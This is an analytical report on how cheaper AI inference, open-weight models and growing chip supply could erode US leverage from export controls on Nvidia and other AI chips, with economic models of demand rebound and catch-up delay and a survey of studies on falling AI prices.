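# Will US-Controlled AI Chips Stay Scarce and Essential? How Cheaper Inference Could Weaken Their Geopolitical Leverage

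## AI chips, who controls them, and what makes control a source of leverage

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of calculations at once, which suits it to the arithmetic in modern AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones, and most of the rest also rely on American designs, software and machinery. This lets the US government decide who may buy them. Since 2022 it has used that power to hold back China's AI industry, and it also uses access to chips to bargain with friendlier countries. Its leverage depends on other countries needing chips that they cannot easily get elsewhere. That need may not last, because running AI keeps getting cheaper, anyone can download strong models, and the world's computing power is growing fast.

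### Training, inference and memory

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets these numbers, and inference is running the finished model to produce an answer. The same chips can do both, but training and inference strain different parts of the chip.

During training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once (a token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word). It can therefore use each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations, and the speed of the arithmetic and of the links between chips limits how fast training runs. When a model writes a reply, it produces one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip must read all the parameters in use from memory again, and it performs only about two operations with each.

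A rough calculation shows the size of the effect for a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, running on a single H200, an Nvidia chip from 2024. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 reads 4.8 trillion bytes a second from its memory and performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Reading all 70 billion bytes for each token limits a single reply to about 69 tokens a second, while the arithmetic units could support about 14,000. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters is shared among them. But each conversation has its own stored context, which also takes up memory and has to be read, so memory becomes the limit again when conversations are long.

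This is why AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data quickly. China could use slower memory instead, but in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judge it unsuitable for large-scale inference.

US export rules, however, measure a chip mainly by how fast it does arithmetic, using total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. The H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across number formats, since a chip typically does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. TPP does not include memory speed, so a low TPP can understate how useful a chip is for inference. Nvidia's H20,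 a chip for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the older H100 but reads its memory faster. The US government also restricts exports of HBM itself, which partly makes up for leaving memory speed out of TPP.

### The supply chain and the reach of US law

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. It does the design work mostly in California, using software that comes largely from American firms. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the processors, mostly in Taiwan, and another step, advanced packaging, joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of that memory, and the American company Micron supplies much of the rest. The factories depend on machines from a few toolmakers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research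 in the United States.

So a typical Nvidia chip comes into being almost entirely outside the United States. US law covers it all the same, through the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out the version for advanced chips. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.) A foreign-made chip falls under the rule if it is on the list of advanced computing items and meets either of two tests:

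- it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to US export regulations; or
- it comes from a plant that is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or from a plant with a major component of which that is true.

American design software can satisfy the software test, and American machines in the factory can satisfy the plant test. For these chips, the rule applies to any location worldwide. The US government has the authority to require a licence for a sale that falls under the rule, but falling under it does not in itself mean that the sale needs one.

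A chip is US-controlled if it falls under that authority, wherever it is made. But the US cannot always enforce that authority. The rule also covers chips that a Chinese factory makes with American tools, yet US officials have no ready way to stop that factory from delivering them to a nearby customer. The rule has been violated even in Taiwan, where Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC.

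The chip supply chain also runs through countries whose governments have their own views on export controls. The United States routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from its equipment controls, on the understanding that their governments will impose matching ones. According to Patel and colleagues, the matching controls often arrive six months late or never, and Chinese buyers stock up in the meantime. They estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement of US memory controls in December 2024 and their enforcement.

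### When control becomes leverage

Leverage is the ability to change what another country can do, or chooses to do, by giving or withholding something it needs. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the standard account of how commerce produces leverage, argues that global business networks tend to gather around a few hubs because newcomers join where others already are, many services grow more valuable as more people use them, and the firms at the centre learn fastest. Although nobody builds these hubs as weapons, a state with authority over one can watch what passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, or shut others out, the chokepoint effect.

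To gain leverage from a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owners to act. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two cases. SWIFT, a messaging service near Brussels, carried payment instructions for about 11,000 financial institutions by 2016, and the United States and its European allies together had the legal means to cut a country's banks off from it. The internet's main hubs are largely in the United States, which used them heavily for surveillance but had no comparable means of making American internet firms exclude other countries. For AI chips, the United States has the necessary legal tools in export licensing and the foreign direct product rule.

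Farrell and Newman's theory does not fit chips perfectly. It grew out of flows of messages and money, and their article mentions supply chains only in passing. Unlike a messaging or payment network, an H200 chip does not become more useful as more people have one. Their counterexample, oil, applies best to chips. The international oil market has so many sellers that it offers no single point of control, and Farrell and Newman expect little coercive power in such markets. Much of the dispute over the future of chip leverage is about how closely the market for computing power will come to resemble the oil market.

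*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, defines a true chokepoint more strictly, as a market in which one country or a group of close allies has a near monopoly, buyers cannot find substitutes in the short term, and the controlling side can do great harm while suffering little itself. Medical masks failed this test. China supplied about three quarters of American mask imports in early 2020, and its export curbs emptied American shelves, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Rare earths pass because a typical mine takes nine years to reach production. Fishman also counts advanced chips as a chokepoint.

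The leverage from controlling AI chips depends on three conditions, each of which can fail in a different way: the chips are scarce, they have no adequate substitute, and the controller can withhold them.

Chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers are all struggling to keep up with demand, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). While the shortage lasts, permission to buy is valuable, and buyers without it have to compete for whatever chips are left. Abundant supply would weaken the leverage this creates by making preferential access less valuable and putting more spare chips on the rental and resale markets, where refused buyers can look for them. Abundance alone would not end that leverage, because a sole controller could still refuse to sell.

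Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the job, and cheaper inference changes the job. If better methods let an older chip do work that needed a new one last year, a country with only older chips loses less when the US government turns it down. Freely available models push the same way, because a country can download one and run it without ever having paid for the training. Neither development improves the lesser chip at all; it just becomes good enough for more purposes. (People may respond by using far more AI, and then demand for the best chips could hold up or even rise.)

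The US government's ability to withhold chips can fail because of rival chips or evasion. It has little control over a chip that Chinese engineers design and a Chinese plant makes. Evasion includes smuggling and remote access, in which a company uses chips in another country's data center over a network without importing them. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. His testimony establishes that smuggling happens but not how much, and a trickle would matter far less than a steady supply.

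### Nvidia's power and the government's

The US government's control over AI chips is different from Nvidia's market power. Fishman comes close to conflating the two by citing Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, more than 85%, as proof of the American chokepoint. That figure probably understates the government's position, because Nvidia's main competitors include AMD, Google and Amazon, which are all American and whose chips come through much the same supply chain and under the same rule. If Google's chips took half of Nvidia's customers, Nvidia would be a much smaller company, but the US government would control about as many chips as before. For the same reason, the $2 trillion fall in Nvidia's market value since October 2026, reported by ABC News, is weak evidence about American leverage, since it reflects what investors expect Nvidia to earn.

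Conversely, Nvidia could keep dominating the market while the government gradually lost control, if officials licensed every sale or smugglers evaded every refusal. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026) told the Senate committee that the government sets policy and Nvidia's duty is to comply. He also conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone.

A company that complies with export rules can still sell less than they allow. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China, although the US government was licensing such sales. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts licensed sales in the quarter just ended at $2.4 billion and notes that Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt. The cause could lie with Nvidia, Beijing or Washington.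 In any case, a government can offer chips as a reward only if a company is willing to deliver them.

### Denying a rival and bargaining with a partner

Governments restrict chips for different purposes, and what serves one purpose can undermine another. Denial is meant to leave a rival weaker, whatever the rival then decides to do. Fishman classes the US chip controls on China as denial and quotes Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, on keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Bargaining is meant to influence another government's decisions by offering it chips, or continued access to them, in return for doing something.

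Fishman illustrates the conflict with Taiwan. If the United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to cut off technology, it should sell China a great deal now, let it become dependent, and keep the threat in reserve. If it wants to make China less capable of invading, it should cut off the technology at once. Both approaches have had advocates inside the Trump administration. Secretary of State Marco Rubio pressed for tighter controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting China "addicted" to American chips.

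Denial and bargaining also fail under different conditions. Denial fails when the rival gets enough computing power for its purposes by any route, however expensive. Bargaining with a partner can fail much earlier, as soon as the partner's next best offer is nearly as good as the American one. A partner that mainly wants to run existing models for its hospitals and ministries may be satisfied with modest chips, but a rival trying to train the world's best model will not be. Cheaper inference therefore probably threatens bargaining sooner than denial.

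Using a chokepoint tends to weaken it, whatever the purpose. Farrell and Newman argue that states stay in a network only while the benefits exceed the costs, and that each use of the network as a weapon raises the costs for anyone who might be targeted next. In their example, the United States cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its American suppliers in 2018, which appears to have prompted China's government to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. China had already set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, but the ban made that existing policy more urgent. Fishman sees the same pattern in finance. After the United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia in 2014, China built its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions and could expand quickly in a crisis.

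The greatest danger to US leverage may come from allies rather than rivals. Farrell and Newman take up political scientist Daniel Drezner's suggestion that American network power is most likely to break down when allies defect, because allies control important hubs themselves or could credibly build alternatives. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in that position in chips. The theory predicts the direction of these reactions but gives little indication of their speed, and it matters a great deal whether the leverage lasts three years or twenty.

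### The position in December 2026

A rule that took effect on November 19 tightened US export controls by targeting remote access to chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sellers now need a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Direct sales to such companies already needed a licence, even when the buyer was a subsidiary abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters in May.

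The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. The stated reason is to keep chips from being diverted to China, but the rule also lets American officials grant or refuse licences for exports to five countries that are not US rivals. At the same time, the bureau formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing chips worldwide that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule.

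US policy on chip exports to China is less strict than it was two years ago. Since January 2026 the bureau has considered licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Under terms President Trump announced in December 2025, the US government takes 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales. These changes did not extend to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

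## Economic theory: when cheaper inference weakens control over chips

Cheaper inference lets a country do more with the few chips it has, but it also increases use, which may leave chips as scarce as before. Two small models help separate these effects. The first covers global demand for chips, and the second covers how far a country with few chips falls behind. Their inputs are illustrative round numbers, not forecasts.

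### Demand and the rebound effect

Say each task comes to need k times less computation and its price falls by the same factor. How much use grows depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. When the price falls k-fold, use grows by k to the power e. Total computation is the number of tasks multiplied by the computation in each, so the number of chips needed changes by

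k^e ÷ k = k^(e − 1)

For a threefold saving (k = 3), the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | Use | Chips needed | Chips needed after three such savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.73 | × 0.58 | × 0.19 |
| 1 | × 3 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 5.20 | × 1.73 | × 5.20 |

The rebound effect is the extra use that follows when something gets cheaper. If use stayed the same, a threefold saving would cut the need for chips to 0.33 of its old level. At an elasticity of 0.5, the need falls only to 0.58, because extra use offsets a little over a third of the saving. At 1, extra use offsets all of it. Above 1, the world needs more chips than before, an outcome economists call the Jevons paradox. As *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recounts, William Stanley Jevons argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and so spread its use.

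Factories cannot quickly add chips, so in the short run more efficient inference changes how much each chip earns. If each chip completes k times as many tasks, the price of a task must fall by a factor of k^(1/e) for buyers to want them all, where e is the price elasticity of demand. A chip's earnings therefore change by a factor of k^(1 − 1/e). With a threefold efficiency gain, they fall to a third at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 44% at 1.5. The same technical advance can make permission to buy a chip far less valuable or noticeably more valuable.

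All of this assumes that the price falls because each task needs less computation. If it falls only because sellers accept lower profits, use still grows but each task needs as much computation as before, so the number of chips needed rises by the full factor of k^e.

### How strongly demand responds

AI demand could plausibly have an elasticity above 1. Some jobs are worth automating only once tokens are cheap enough, so a fall in price can add whole new kinds of work at once. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can leave the system congested even though each job is cheaper to serve. Users may also spend the savings on better answers. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on AI and company structure, argues that demand for deeper reasoning rises as the price per token falls.

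Past efficiency gains have had mixed effects on consumption and spending. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that when energy efficiency improves, increased use usually offsets only part of the savings. More efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000 as computation became vastly cheaper, but its share of GDP shrank after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI attributes the decline to saturation, since a person who owns one phone has little use for a second.

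Epoch AI expects that demand for AI won't saturate if AI can replace human labour, because wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%. If progress had stalled at chatbots, the same reasoning would suggest that demand would fall once everyone had a good one.

Direct estimates of the elasticity are close to 1. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy tokens from many companies. They compared sellers of the same open-weight model, so that differences in model quality could not distort the result, and found an elasticity of about 1.1. Part of that is customers switching between sellers, which adds nothing to total use. Demirer and colleagues therefore put the elasticity of the whole market substantially lower and read their results as evidence against a Jevons paradox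 in the short run. They do not rule one out in the long run, since firms take time to work out what to use AI for. Glucksman (2026), using data from the same marketplace, estimates an elasticity of about 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed size of the potential market.

A price cut in the summer of 2026 shows how easily switching between models can be mistaken for new demand. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra models sold on OpenRouter at effective discounts of 90% and 60% for most of a 19-day promotion. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. If the discounts caused all of that growth, the price elasticities would be about 1.1 and 1.9. But roughly three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models. Both had also launched less than three weeks before the promotion, so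 their use was probably growing anyway.

The demand model requires an estimate of how total use responds, over years, to a saving that everyone shares, and none of these studies measures quite that. If the true elasticity is near 1, efficiency alone has little effect on demand for chips. A threefold efficiency gain cuts the number needed by 10% at an elasticity of 0.9 and raises it by 12% at 1.1. A glut would then have to come mainly from growth in chip supply, or from people running out of new uses for AI.

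### How long a shortage of chips delays a country

Even if chips stay scarce, a country may need fewer of them. Imagine that a country has 1/25 of its rival's computing power, and that both want to build a model with some fixed capability. The computation this takes falls g-fold every year. The rival succeeds as soon as the requirement drops to what it can afford. The country has to wait for a further 25-fold drop, which takes

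ln 25 ÷ ln g years.

That is 2.9 years if needs fall threefold a year, and 1.4 years if they fall tenfold.

The 25-to-1 ratio is illustrative but not unrealistic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chip output at about 4% of Nvidia's, on assumptions generous to Huawei. But that figure compares two companies' production in one year, and the gap between two countries' total stocks can be much smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States roughly ten times China's computing power, which would mean a delay of 2.1 years at the threefold rate.

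The rate of algorithmic progress matters more than the ratio, and estimates of it differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts the standard estimate for training, about 3× a year, with 16× to 60× a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. The delay shrinks to 14 months at 16× a year and to a little over nine months at 60×.

A government can shorten the wait further by devoting a larger share of its chips to one training run. If its share is five times its rival's, the gap for that run is 5 to 1 and the delay at the threefold rate is about a year and a half. RAND compares this to a manufacturer with fewer production lines, which can still make a flagship product but not many others alongside it. Even without concentrating its chips this way, a government that doubles its stock of computing power every year cuts the original delay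 from 2.9 years to 1.8. If it can download or steal the finished model, it doesn't have to wait.

Efficiency does not help in the same way with the number of copies a country can run. Suppose the rival can run a million copies of a model and the country can run 40,000. If each copy then needs a third of the compute, they can run three million and 120,000, which is still a ratio of 25 to 1. Whether 120,000 copies are enough depends on what they are used for.

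### The access effect and the performance effect

The delay model follows one capability and ignores what the rival does next. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put both parts of the story together. In their model, a developer spends money on training, the price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs. Better hardware and better algorithms therefore have two effects at once:

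- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model, and this includes the money of those who were already ahead.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the result with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a budget that stays the same from year to year. The large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has reached a better one, so the three stay in the same order even as capabilities spread.

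This result depends on further improvement being possible. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and extra spending can't improve much on that. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and it lets smaller developers catch up because the access effect continues while the performance effect fades. A ceiling can also be purely practical. Software that has to recognise only a fixed set of spoken commands gains nothing from recognising rare words more accurately.

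Relaxing the model's assumptions mostly favours the leader. In practice, large developers have raised their spending much faster than small ones, and they no longer publish many of their best methods. The large exception is the release of open-weight models, which gives anyone the result of an expensive training run. Some methods also work better at large scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the research group MIT FutureTech, traces most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to innovations that help more as computation increases. A country with 1/25 of the chips may therefore get less than the full threefold improvement each year, which would make its delay longer than the simple formula implies.

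Finding such methods also takes chips. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. More recently, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* reported that the model had helped make itself cheaper to run. If that becomes common, whoever can run the most copies of the best model will also find savings fastest.

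### Longer reasoning makes inference a source of ability

Pilz and colleagues wrote mainly about training. In 2023 it was reasonable to think of a finished model's ability as fixed, with inference determining only how many people could use it. That is no longer true of models that reason at length before answering, because they produce many more tokens per question to try out steps and check them, which improves their answers to hard questions. OpenAI's *Builders guide to GPT‑5.6* tells developers that the company's cheaper models, with more computation at run time, can often perform about as well as its earlier flagships.

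Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, and the historian Chris Miller discussed export controls in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from the end of 2024. Heim explained that a model that takes ten seconds to answer instead of one occupies the chips for ten times as long, and nobody else can use them meanwhile. A country short of chips must then either serve fewer people or give worse answers. Miller asked whether the case for controls was shifting from stopping particular dangerous applications towards limiting a rival's productivity in general. Heim said it depends, but added that any given capability becomes easier to reach over time, which makes it hard to build a national security policy around specific capabilities.

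With more computing power at run time, a country can solve more problems using the same model. As a rough illustration, take a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass a test, and suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. A country with enough computing power for one attempt has a 10% chance of solving the problem. A rival with 25 times as much can make 25 attempts, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 93%.

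Suppose both sides become three times as efficient. The country can now make three attempts, which raises its chances to 27%, while its rival was already close to certain and has little left to gain. On a much harder problem, where one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the same gain lifts the country from 0.1% to 0.3% and the rival from 2.5% to 7.2%. In percentage points, the gap therefore narrows on problems the rival has nearly mastered and widens on problems that are very hard for both. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that lacks the right idea will tend to miss it every time, and this limits how much repetition helps. More reasoning does not always help, either. One customer quoted in OpenAI's guide got its best results from GPT-5.6 at a low reasoning setting.

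Longer reasoning at run time makes computing power more valuable, but this strengthens US controls only if they cover the kind of chip that inference needs. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that a shift towards inference improved China's position, because the rules were aimed at training and allowed exports of Nvidia's H20, whose fast memory suits inference.

### Whether efficiency makes controls obsolete

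Many critics think advances in software have made the chip controls outdated. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the policy rests on a hardware-centred view of AI that no longer fits the technology, because developers can now improve models through better algorithms, better designs and cheaper inference. It cites DeepSeek as a Chinese company that adapted to a chip shortage in this way. It adds that smuggling gets chips past the controls, and that countries benefit more from spreading AI through society than from owning the single best model.

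Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, goes further in his *Fortune* article *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025). He argues that advanced chips "simply reduce the cost of AI" and that China can cut the cost in other ways, because it has cheaper engineering and energy, is good at packaging and connecting chips, and can use software to reduce the number it needs. In his view, facial recognition, medical imaging, logistics and many uses of robotics can run on chips that China makes itself. Kumar also saw signs that the benefits of the most advanced models were levelling off.

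The usual reply is that efficiency helps whoever has more chips. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, argues that efficiency gains have made access to vast computing power more important. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that more chips help because they let a company run more experiments and serve more users quickly. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, likewise expects computing power to be decisive because "frontier AI increasingly rewards scale".

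Both sides are partly right. Kumar is correct that a worse chip mainly raises costs, since enough weak chips can often do the work of a strong one, but the size of the increase matters. A state will pay 25 times too much for a few systems that its army badly needs, but it cannot do the same for every office and factory in the country. Frontier models have also improved a great deal since late 2025, when Kumar saw them levelling off. Chatham House concedes that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. It also recommends thresholds on the computing power used for training and limits on who may run models and at what scale, measures that would be of little use if computing power no longer mattered.

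The reply also has a weakness, because a country with fewer chips may still be able to do what it wants even if a rival can do more. When a hospital's software already reads X-rays as well as the images allow, its patients are no worse off if a hospital abroad has 25 times as many chips.

The two camps agree that spreading AI through the economy matters most. Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that nations gain power by putting new technologies to work throughout their economies. RAND also puts wide deployment above having the best model, but concludes that this makes chips more important. It compares AI systems to employees and reasons that a country with ten times the computing power can put ten times as many to work. The two camps disagree about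 how much computing power widespread use will take, since millions of agents that reason for hours need vastly more than small models that check invoices.

### Fixed thresholds and relative contests

Whether cheaper inference weakens the controls therefore depends on the use. Some uses require only a fixed quality and quantity of AI, and computing power beyond that adds almost nothing. In others, people compete directly, so a system's value depends on how it compares with the opponent's.

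Facial recognition is a threshold use. A government that wants to match faces at its borders needs a certain accuracy and enough capacity for the number of travellers. If that takes 100 times the computing power it can spare today, and the computing power required falls threefold a year, the government can run the system in 4.2 years without any more chips. At tenfold a year, it can do so in two. Controls can delay the system until then, but afterwards refusing to sell the government better chips no longer affects this use, however many chips other countries have.

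Cyber conflict is closer to a relative contest. Suppose one country's agents search a widely used program for flaws to exploit while another country's agents search it for flaws to repair. A flaw is most useful to whichever side finds it first. A threefold saving speeds up both searches, so the side with 25 times the computing power keeps its advantage. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading as another example, since a trader can profit from being only slightly faster than everyone else.

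Even in a contest, having more chips does not guarantee success. An attacker may need to find only one flaw in a program, while the defender has to find and fix them all, and any program has a limited number. Pilz and colleagues expect the balance between attack and defence to differ by field, and they single out biotechnology as one where the attacker may have the advantage. In that field, a lead in computing power might give little protection once the capability had spread.

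Most commercial use looks more like the threshold kind. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues scored the models used on OpenRouter on a common index of ability. The best available model scored above 0.7, but half of all tokens came from models at about 0.44 or below. The models used for translation averaged 0.32, and those used for programming averaged 0.51. Programmers moved to new models soon after each release, while people asking trivia questions often stayed with old ones. However, these figures count tokens and don't measure strategic importance. The uses that lead a government to withhold chips from a rival, such as cyber operations and AI research itself, may be a small part of the market but the part where relative computing power matters most.

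## Price studies: how fast inference is getting cheaper, and why

Most studies of AI prices find that a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, but their estimates of the annual drop range from less than twofold to 900-fold. The rate matters for chip controls because a country short of chips benefits when a task takes less computation, though prices can also fall for other reasons.

### Why the estimates differ

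The highest estimates come from tracking the lowest price per token among models that meet a set standard. In March 2025, Epoch AI set thresholds using well-known models' scores on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For each threshold, it recorded every new low in price and fitted a line through those lows. The declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell 40-fold a year.

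These trend lines are fitted to very few models. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and in December 2024 Microsoft's small model Phi 4 beat its score for $0.12. That is a fall of about 27-fold a year, but the line through all six record-setting models is steeper. The 900-fold figure appears to come from four models over seven months. In that time, the price of matching GPT-4o on the same exam fell from $7.50 to $0.12. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

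The price per token also doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models use a great many, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that the 2025 figures do not account for them.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) priced whole benchmark runs instead. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, taken from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They had 138 prices covering 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices covering 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

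Their regression predicts the logarithm of a run's cost from the model's score and the date, so the coefficient on the date shows how fast the cost falls among models with equal scores. In the main version they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, which left 53 observations for GPQA Diamond. On that benchmark, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). They summarise these results as 5 to 10 times a year. For software bugs the estimate was 4.7-fold, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all. Strong models got cheaper much faster than weak ones, with costs falling 31-fold a year in the top bracket of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the bottom one.

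Other data on the cost of whole tasks show faster declines. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems in which models write and revise code, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months from mid-2023 to mid-2025. That is roughly 64-fold a year, though other ways of fitting the same data give 33-fold to about 145-fold. The cost of matching GPT-4 fell more slowly, from about 60 cents a task to 0.14 cents in two years, or about 20-fold a year.

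*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the most recent large study, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. It tracks the lowest price for each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. By mid-2026, the same score cost $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026). That price fell much faster than the average in Roodman (2026), so the example is unusually favourable.

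All these figures are for a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper model is good enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead covers the whole market. It matches 21,024 posted prices to a capability score estimated from 64 benchmarks, and finds that the price of a token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The decline came entirely from better models arriving at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year. Zhu could not establish any decline in the cost of a completed task, but the task data cover only 14 of the 87 cheapest-route models in Roodman's data, so this result does not contradict the 13-fold figure.

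*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) sorts models by price per million input tokens into economy (under $0.50), mid-tier ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (over $5). Prices halved every 1.1 years in the economy tier, 1.55 years in the mid-tier and 3.6 years in the flagship tier. The samples are small (23, 25 and 12 prices), and the flagship curve explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. A model that becomes cheap enough also drops out of its tier, so sorting by price hides part of the decline in the price of a given ability.

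The table converts the results to a common scale.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token at a fixed score | To early 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| WeirdML data | Cheapest task at a fixed score | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | About 64× |
| Roodman | Cheapest answer at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
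| Zhu | Tokens across the market, at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4× to 2.4× |
| Du | Tokens within a price tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2× to 1.9× |

The studies of the cheapest way to reach a fixed score are the most relevant to chip controls, because a government with few chips will be looking for it. The market-wide figures are closer to what ordinary customers pay.

### What a list price leaves out

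A posted price reflects the cost of computation, hardware and electricity, plus a profit or minus a loss, and outsiders see only the total. OpenAI, for instance, discounted GPT-5.6 Luna by 90% without reducing the computation the model needed.

A price gap between two sellers is just as hard to interpret. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power, arguing that nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. But the gap could also be explained by R1 needing less computation than o1, or by DeepSeek accepting a very thin margin or a loss.

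Large customers often pay less than the list price because of discounts for bulk contracts, reused text or work that can wait. Zhu notes that if these discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than his index. Prices also vary with speed. SemiAnalysis reports that many of its own engineers like paying six times the price for answers that arrive 2.5 times as fast. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider of each model partly to avoid confusing price changes with speed changes.

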